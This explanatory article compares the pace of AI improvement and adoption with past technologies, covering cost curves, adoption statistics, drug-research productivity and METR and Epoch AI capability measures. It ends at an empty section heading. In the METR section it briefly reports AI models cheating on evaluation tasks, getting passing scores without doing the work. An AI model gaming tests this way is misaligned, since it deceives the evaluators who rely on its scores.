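# How fast AI improves and spreads compared with past technologies

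## Five ways to measure how fast a technology moves

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or reading an X-ray. Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, politicians, executives and researchers have often called AI the fastest-moving technology in history, usually comparing it with electricity, the car, radio, the personal computer or the internet. The claim is hard to test, mostly because "fast" can mean at least five things, and a technology may be fast in one sense and slow in another.

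The most obvious measure is the improvement rate, which is the yearly percentage change in what a technology can do or in what a fixed level of performance costs. A lamp that gives more light for the same electricity has improved, even if nobody buys it.

Replacement happens when a new version of a product, called a generation, takes the old one's place in its maker's main line. Generations can follow each other quickly with little improvement. A carmaker, for example, can restyle a model every year without changing the engine. Deciding what counts as a generation takes some judgement. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Comin and Hobijn (2008) distinguish a new version of the tractor from the first tractor ever built, and only the new version is a generation.

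Another measure is diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population or an economy. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, places it after invention and innovation in a sequence that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Diffusion is usually measured by the adoption rate, the share of people, households or firms that use the technology, by some stated definition of use. This rate leaves out intensity of use, which is how often and how much each adopter uses the technology. Someone who opens a laptop once a month counts the same as someone who works on one all day. A technology can also work well and still spread slowly. *The Internet as Hyperbole*, a critical history of adoption statistics, recounts that experimenters had shown by 1601 that citrus fruit prevents scurvy, but the British Navy only began handing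 it out on long voyages in 1795.

The other two speeds describe how quickly society responds. The evidence lag is the time from a product's entry to the market until there is good evidence of a harm it causes. The legal lag is the time from the start of a technology's mass market until the first law written specifically for it. General law on fraud, negligence or contract doesn't count, because it covers a new product from its first day on sale.

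### Doubling times

Many technologies improve exponentially for long stretches, meaning that performance grows by the same factor each year rather than by the same amount, as in linear growth. People usually describe exponential growth by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity doubles 12/d times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

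| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly factor | Factor after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 | 380 |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 | about 100,000 |

The 24-month row is the familiar form of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. To convert a yearly growth factor F to a doubling time d in months, use d = 12 × log 2 / log F.

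Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in long-range forecasts. A quantity that doubles every seven months multiplies by 380 in five years, compared with 1,024 if it doubles every six months. An estimate based on two or three years of data can easily be off by a month, and that error can nearly triple a five-year forecast.

Percentages can also cause confusion. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, it rises by 41%, while the price of a fixed level of performance falls by 29%. Someone who compares one technology's 41% rise with another's 29% fall may see a difference in speed where there is none.

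Any two doubling times can be compared as numbers, but the comparison measures relative progress only if a doubling means roughly the same thing on both scales. Doubling the transistors on a chip does not make a computer twice as useful, and doubling a car's horsepower does not halve the time it takes to get to work.

### The adoption curve

Adoption cannot double for ever, since it runs out of people. The standard picture is an S: a slow start, a steep middle, then a levelling off. The logistic formula gives the curve:

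N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here N(t) is the share of the population using the technology in year t, K is the ceiling that share approaches, r sets how steep the curve is, m is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equivalently, growth at any moment equals r × N × (1 − N/K). The curve has this shape because growth is proportional both to the number of existing users, who show the technology to others, and to the share of eventual users who have yet to adopt it.

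Suppose the ceiling is 80% of households, r is 0.5 and the midpoint falls in year 10. Adoption is then 0.5% in year 0, 6% in year 5, 40% in year 10, 74% in year 15 and 79.5% in year 20. The number of users grows elevenfold between years 0 and 5 but only by about 8% between years 15 and 20, though nothing about the product or the process has changed. A young technology will therefore almost automatically have a higher growth rate than an old one.

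A worse problem for forecasters is that early data show how fast adoption is growing but very little about where it will stop. Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is practically indistinguishable from exponential growth, and a curve that will level off at 20% of households can pass through the same early points as one that will level off at 80%.

The S-shape also depends on counting adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic path when the measure includes intensity of use. For example, a country's electricity use can keep growing every year after its last house is wired.

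### When the clock starts

To compare technologies at the same age, someone has to choose a year zero for each. The choice can settle the answer.

Around 2000, a widely repeated statistic was that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the internet only four. *The Internet as Hyperbole* traces the wording to a 1998 report from the US Department of Commerce. The report counted the internet's four years from 1993, when the graphical web browser Mosaic was released, to 1997, when worldwide use reached roughly 50 million. Different starting years give widely different results, even with the same end point.

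| Starting event for the internet | Year | Years to 50 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of packet switching | 1964 | 33 |
| ARPANET, the US research network, begins operating | 1969 | 28 |
| Introduction of the Internet Protocol | 1983 | 14 |
| First commercial access providers | 1989 | 8 |
| World Wide Web | 1990 | 7 |
| Mosaic browser | 1993 | 4 |

The 38-year figure for radio had a different fault. It came from an investment bank's graph that showed about 50 million American radio users in 1960, or 28% of the population, which no other statistics of the time support. *The Internet as Hyperbole* recounts everything for the United States, starting from when people had settled what each technology was for: 1920 for radio (the first commercial broadcasting station), 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet. Ten years on, radio had 56 million users, television 80 million and the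 internet 79 million. As a share of the population, the internet spread the slowest of the three. Only the telephone took decades, about 43 years from the first switchboard in 1878, where the paper starts its count.

These counts are rough. They treat everyone in a connected household as a user, which probably overstates how fast the internet and the telephone spread. The internet also had some 400,000 American users in the year treated as its start, and later absorbed online services with millions of existing subscribers. The 1920 start date for radio is debatable, since Oliver Lodge had demonstrated a wireless telegraph in 1894.

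Other researchers start the count at different points. Comin and Hobijn count from invention, which they date to 1973 for the personal computer, 1983 for the internet and 1882 for electricity, when the Pearl Street power station opened in New York. A historian of science might prefer to date electricity to 1831, when Michael Faraday discovered induction, which generators rely on, or to 1800, the year of Alessandro Volta's battery. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* counts from the first mass-market version, roughly the first to sell a million units or subscriptions. That moves the personal computer to August 1981, with the IBM PC, and the internet to April 1995, when the US government retired its research backbone and commercial traffic took over. The two rules differ by eight years for the computer and twelve for the internet. The published version of Comin and Hobijn's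 study (2010) reports that countries adopted technologies on average 45 years after invention, which is not comparable to a count from the first mass-market product.

AI has at least five candidates for year zero:

- 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field under its present name. By this date AI is 70 years old in December 2026.
- 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin (14 years).
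- 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models (nine years).
- 2020, when the company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many kinds of task from a few written examples (six years).
- November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT (four years).

The sensible start date for AI depends on which speed is being measured. AI is older than the personal computer and took far longer to reach the public if the count starts in 1956, but it is very new if the count starts with ChatGPT in November 2022. For diffusion, the 2022 date matches the mass-market rule that the St. Louis Fed applies to computers and the internet, although AI already had users by then, in machine translation and spam filters for instance, as the internet did in 1989. A record of improvement should start earlier, because laboratories were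 raising performance long before there was anything to sell, and starting with ChatGPT leaves out most of that history.

### Why speed matters to institutions

Legislatures, regulators and courts need time to learn about a technology and to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this as a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, firms have invested in the design, users have arranged their lives around it, and "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

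Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which is largely about how to escape the dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he never claimed it was insurmountable. He advised favouring technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo, keeping several options open, and building many small units rather than a few huge ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle.

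Some critics think Collingridge's contrast between early and late is too simple, because engineers and users keep shaping a technology in the middle of its development. Genus and Stirling add that he gave no method for deciding who counts as affected, or for giving those people real influence. Knowledge alone is also not enough for control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support among the requirements for effective control.

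Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if parliaments could legislate overnight, but their slowness adds what legal scholars call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The phrase was already the subtitle of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) says the pacing problem makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, which seems right because slow institutions lose part of the short period in which change is easy.

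Part of the trouble is that statutes often assume conditions won't change. In 1990 the US Congress tied a graduated set of duties in the Clean Air Act to the ozone standard then in force. When the Environmental Protection Agency revised the standard in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. The other part is that legal proceedings are slow. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct towards its competitors, some of it six years old. The judges remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

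Some people defend slow legal change. Courts follow precedent so that people can plan, and a rule adopted too early may lock in an inferior design. Law can also move faster than research, as when American juries had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before there was adequate data.

Generations passed is the length of a delay divided by the time between generations of a product, which gives the number of new versions that appear before the delay ends. It accounts for how often the product changes, since six years is a long time in software but a short one in bridge-building. For example, a firm might release a new electric heater every six months, while doctors need three years to establish that the coating on the original model gives off a harmful vapour. By then six generations have passed, and shops stopped selling the original model long ago. If the firm changed its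 heater only every six years, the figure would be 0.5, and the evidence would arrive while shops still sold the model that was studied.

The score does not show whether the evidence is out of date. All six successors may have the same coating, in which case the doctors' finding applies to them all. Or the firm may have replaced the coating in the second model with one that nobody has studied.

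## How fast past technologies improved

Engineers and economists have compiled performance curves, which are records of cost or performance over many years, for dozens of technologies. The best known is the one behind Moore's law, which describes exponential improvement in computer chips. Researchers later found the same pattern in products outside computing, including beer and offshore gas pipelines, though at far slower rates than memory chips.

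### Two rules for falling costs

In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit in year t, and μ is the drift, which is negative if the cost is falling. Each year the cost changes by a fraction e^μ − 1. A drift of −0.10 makes the product about 10% cheaper each year, but a drift of −0.50 makes it only 39% cheaper, because the 50% rate applies to a cost that shrinks throughout the year.

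Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacture, proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

p = a × x^(−w)

The cost of a unit is ax^(−w), where x is cumulative output (the number of units ever made), a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.32 means a 20% saving. A factory that has made 100 aeroplanes needs to make only 100 more to get that saving, but after 10,000 it needs to make another 10,000. The usual explanation for the falling cost is learning by doing, in which workers and engineers get better at making a thing by making it.

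The two laws are equivalent when cumulative output, x, grows by a constant percentage each year. If x grows as e^(rt), Wright's formula becomes Moore's formula with μ = −w × r. For example, if output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year. In such cases, it is impossible to tell from the cost record alone whether time or production is responsible.

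Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best. Moore's law came close behind because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology. A rule that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

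The difference between the laws matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If production causes the savings, buying panels today makes later ones cheaper, but if costs simply fall with time, the government could wait. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, warn that falling prices may also cause production to rise, since people buy more of a product when its price drops. They also cite cases where a technology improved a lot with hardly any production.

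Wartime production is a better test of whether making more of a product lowers its cost, because armies order more weapons whether or not the price has fallen. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, which found that growing production experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. So production seems to lower costs, but probably by less than a simple reading of Wright's law would suggest.

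### Sixty-six cost records

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered 66 cost series for chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. In 53 of them the cost fell by a statistically significant amount. The other 13 included crude oil, petrol, American maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. Converting some of their drifts into yearly changes gives the following:

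| Technology | Drift (μ) | Change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | −57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | 17 months |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.45 | −36% | 18 months |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | −0.08 | −8% | 9 years |
| PVC, a typical chemical | −0.07 | −7% | 10 years |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | −2% | 35 years |
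| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | +14% | doubles in 5 years |

At these rates, transistors would become about 150 times cheaper in ten years, while the price of PVC would only halve. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has no long-term trend and is about the same as in 1890.

Farmer and Lafond used whatever data series they could find, so the table is not a representative sample of all technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, and the solar series ends in 2013. The DNA figure is based on 13 years of very erratic data, compared with 38 years of data for transistors. I would also treat the nuclear figure with suspicion.

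The series covers 20 years. An increase of 14% a year over that period would multiply the cost about twelvefold, but Farmer and Lafond say that American nuclear costs generally rose by a factor of two or three.

Prices are also hard to compare over time because products change. Television sets are much better than they used to be, so their price alone understates the improvement. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any decade, but making it cleaner and safer has pushed up the price of coal and nuclear power.

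The economist William Nordhaus avoided this problem in a 1996 study of lighting by measuring the price of light itself, rather than the price of candles, lamps or bulbs. Prices per unit of light are comparable across candles, gas and electricity, and they capture gains that a price index for lamps would miss. Singh and colleagues count his study among the evidence that technologies improve exponentially over long periods.

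The percentage rate of improvement may change over very long periods. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing, including later work by Nordhaus, found faster-than-exponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may hold only over spans of 50 years or less. A long exponential trend also usually combines several technologies. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the cost of DNA data, describes such trends as a series of overlapping S-curves, with each design improving quickly and then leveling off as another takes over.

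### Why forecasts get worse with distance

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's value is last year's value plus the steady drift μ and a random shock n(t). If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels one year, the next year's improvement starts from that higher price. In the older approach, which fits a straight trend line, the price would return to the line.

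This model gives two reasons why errors grow with time. New shocks keep piling up, and any mistake in the estimated drift repeats itself every year. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the mistaken drift. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error, which is the square root, is therefore about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With 16 yearly changes, the ten-year figure drops from 30 to about 16.

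To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on only six years of data and for up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version predicts. This seems to be because shocks are correlated over time, with one good year tending to follow another. The model fitted well once they allowed for this. Progress was slightly slower than forecast over the longest periods, though few series were long enough to test that.

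They also found that fast-improving technologies are harder to predict. On their fitted line, a technology with a drift of −0.10 has a typical yearly shock of about 0.10, while one with a drift of −0.50 has a shock of about 0.40. This makes a new, fast-moving technology such as AI harder to forecast, and its short record adds to the difficulty.

A 2013 forecast of solar module prices was based on 33 yearly changes. Its central estimate was that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Experts' forecasts rarely come with a tested margin of error, and they can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. For example, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

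### Estimating improvement from patents

Most technologies have no long record of cost or performance. Singh and colleagues tried to fill the gap with American patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015. They sorted about five million patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. They found the domains by looking for overlaps between the American and international patent classification systems. For example, 20,575 patents fell under internal combustion engines in both.

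They then measured every patent's centrality, meaning how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Citation habits differ between fields and periods, so they compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the citation network and converted the result to a score between 0 and 1. A domain with a high average score draws on and contributes to many other inventions.

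Researchers had measured improvement directly in 30 technologies, and Singh and colleagues used these to relate average centrality, X, to the yearly improvement rate, K. Leaving out a correction term, the fitted equation is

K = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

An average score of 0.5 gives a rate of about 15% a year, and adding 0.1 to the score nearly doubles the rate.

Across all 1,757 domains, the equation gives improvement rates from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for managing computer networks. The average is 19%, but more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 improve faster than the 36.5% that the researchers use for computer chips. The equation gives 2.8% for candles and 16.6% for lighting systems, which fits the idea that light became cheap mainly because people stopped using candles.

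All 20 of the fastest-improving domains involve software, possibly because programmers can divide software into modules and change one without disturbing the rest. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, argue that technologies improve more slowly when their parts interact strongly, because a change that helps one part may harm another. Machines that carry power are especially hard to divide up because engineers have to match the parts to each other and deal with side effects such as waste heat. The other factor Basnet and Magee identify is scaling, or how performance responds to a change in a part's size. For example, shrinking a transistor makes it faster and cheaper and cuts its power use.

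The software figures are also the least reliable. Basnet and Magee give a range of 3% to 65% a year for directly measured rates, but the estimated rate for each of the 20 fastest domains is above 140%. The equation is therefore being applied far outside the range of cases used to fit it. It is also being applied to a field where, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, people have rarely measured performance over long periods. One of the 20 domains, software for controlling car engines, has an estimated rate of 176% a year, compared with 14% for the engines themselves. Software patents may score highly partly because many other inventions use software, whether or not the software is improving that fast.

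The 228.8% figure is ambiguous. Singh and colleagues describe their rates as yearly percentage changes, which would make performance 3.3 times as high after a year. But their formula uses the rate, K, as an exponent, like the drift in Moore's law, which would make performance almost ten times as high. The two readings hardly differ for candles, whose rate is low. The ranking of domains is therefore more trustworthy than the highest figures. The patents stop in 2015, so neither the ranking nor the figures cover today's AI models.

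### Medicines and Eroom's law

Drug research, by contrast, became less productive between 1950 and 2010. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* recounts that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold over that period, halving about every nine years.

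The fall happened while many drug research tools were improving. DNA sequencing became cheaper even faster than computer chips did, and laboratories learned to screen chemical compounds in bulk. Scannell argues that these gains did little for the hardest step, predicting whether a compound will work in patients. Where laboratory tests and animal experiments predicted this well, as with bacterial infections and high blood pressure, companies found good drugs decades ago. Those drugs are now cheap generics, often at about a tenth of the original price, and a new drug has to beat them to be worth developing. Companies have turned instead to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory tests are poor. Some productive older methods were also abandoned for good reason, because doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would now horrify people.

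Eroom's law measures the productivity of research, not how fast a product improves. Yearly drug approvals held at about 20 to 30 until around 2010 while spending grew, and old drugs stay useful when new ones arrive. Patients can therefore have better and cheaper medicines every year even as each new one costs more to find. Approvals are also a crude measure, because a minor variation counts as much as a COVID-19 vaccine.

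The long fall in drug approvals per dollar seems to have stopped around 2010. Scannell reports that yearly approvals have roughly doubled since then. *The endless frontier?*, an analysis of pharmaceutical research, also finds signs of recovery, including biological markers that help doctors match cancer treatments to patients. But Scannell calls the upturn modest compared with the earlier fall, and part of it comes from drugs for rare diseases, which each help fewer people.

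Figures for the largest companies suggest a similar, limited recovery. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) found that 16 of them spent $1.54 trillion on research between 2001 and 2020 and launched 251 new drugs, or $6.16 billion per drug. Their combined output rose from an average of 9.1 drugs a year in the first decade to 15.7 in the second. Dividing each decade's spending by its output gives about $7.0 billion per drug in the first and $5.7 billion in the second, although much of the research behind a drug takes place years before its approval.

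Costs and profits look less encouraging. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a review of its yearly studies of large drug companies, reports that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The expected return on research spending fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Most of that recovery came from GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Excluding them, Deloitte calculates a return of 2.9% in 2025, down from 3.8% the year before.

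## How fast AI capability improves, and whether the figures are comparable

Performance curves for chips, solar panels and DNA sequencing usually track a cost. The best-known curves for AI track scores on tests called benchmarks, but the leading models get close to the maximum score on most benchmarks within a year or two. To get a longer record, some researchers measure the length of task a model can complete, and others combine dozens of benchmarks into a single scale.

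### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method, which METR still uses, now with more tasks.

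METR measures how long tasks take people by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. METR then gives each model the same tasks, along with software that lets it use tools, and runs six attempts at each. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating, where a model gets a passing score without doing the work.

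For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so METR takes the horizon from the 50% point on the curve. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

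The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the frontier models (the most capable of their time) and fit a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so someone who already knows the project might finish a two-hour task sooner.

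### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of leading models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. They estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-tested 14 models. The doubling time depended heavily on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly factor, new tasks |
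|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 |

METR did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores throughout. The 131-day doubling time has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, equivalent to growth by a factor of 4.8 to 10.6 per year.

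Changing the tasks accounts for part of the shorter doubling time. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. This made the trend between the two models steeper, though the models themselves had not changed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR had changed the tasks again, adding much longer and more open-ended ones. The January estimates were 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so the drop from 4.3 to 3.6 months is not good evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

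The method is weakest on very long tasks. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 the next month, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has also had to remove or rewrite tasks, in some cases because models could cheat on them too easily.

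Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors, including METR's omission of failed attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it, and the reanalysis could not rule one out. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

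The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. METR pointed out in January 2026 that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months involve other people. It therefore does not know whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

METR's November update also tested judgement, which is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Models may lag on judgement partly because developers train them by reinforcement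 learning, which rewards successful attempts. Success is easy to reward when a computer can check the answer at once, but hard when it takes months to learn whether a research idea was good.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Joining benchmarks together is like comparing pupils who sat different exams. If enough pupils sat more than one exam, the overlapping results show which exams were harder. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this idea on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

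score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, if this year's best model scores 50% on a benchmark with an α of 2, the best models over the next three years would score 75%, 90% and 96%. Someone watching only the benchmark would think progress was slowing, although capability had grown by the same amount each year.

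The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale from Epoch AI, the research group where several of the paper's authors work. The units are arbitrary, since the model fits equally well if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

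A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that used images.

The scale tracks METR's time horizons fairly closely. In the fitted relationship, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which corresponds to a doubling time of about four months. Linear progress on the scale therefore appears as exponential growth in time horizons.

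### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace and found that the frontier's yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69 in April 2024. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the test falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is a more careful test. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each:

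- a single straight line
- one line for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another line for the rest
- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that keep getting steeper, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a finite date

They judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. They fitted it to results up to a past date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. They also ran versions with daily data, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise appear to be making faster progress.

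Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. Across those three, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish the current rate or whether it will keep rising.

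WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on these conditions in training. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

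METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

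### The falling cost of a given ability

A model can improve because its developer uses more computation to train it or because the developer uses better methods. Ho and colleagues separated the two with the formula

C = k × log F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a family share the same methods but differ in computation. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the computation adds about 0.39 units of capability.

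Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing by k (0.168) and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Reaching a given level of capability therefore took about a sixth as much computation each year as the year before, which is about a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency as usually defined.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold a year based on one LLaMA family and twentyfold based on another, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

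With computation held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the frontier's total gain. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, and by that measure the computation needed fell about ninefold a year.

Prices can fall faster than training requirements. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $60 per million output tokens, which are words or parts of words. In July 2024 it launched GPT-4o mini at $0.60. The two models score 1.60 and 1.66 on Ho and colleagues' scale, so the price of roughly the same performance fell a hundredfold in 16 months, or about 32-fold a year.

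That comparison covers only one pair of models, and launch prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as costs. A small model can also match a larger one on benchmarks but be worse at work the benchmarks don't cover. Reasoning models write many more tokens before they reply, so a lower price per token does not always make an answer cheaper.

### AI beside transistors and DNA sequencing

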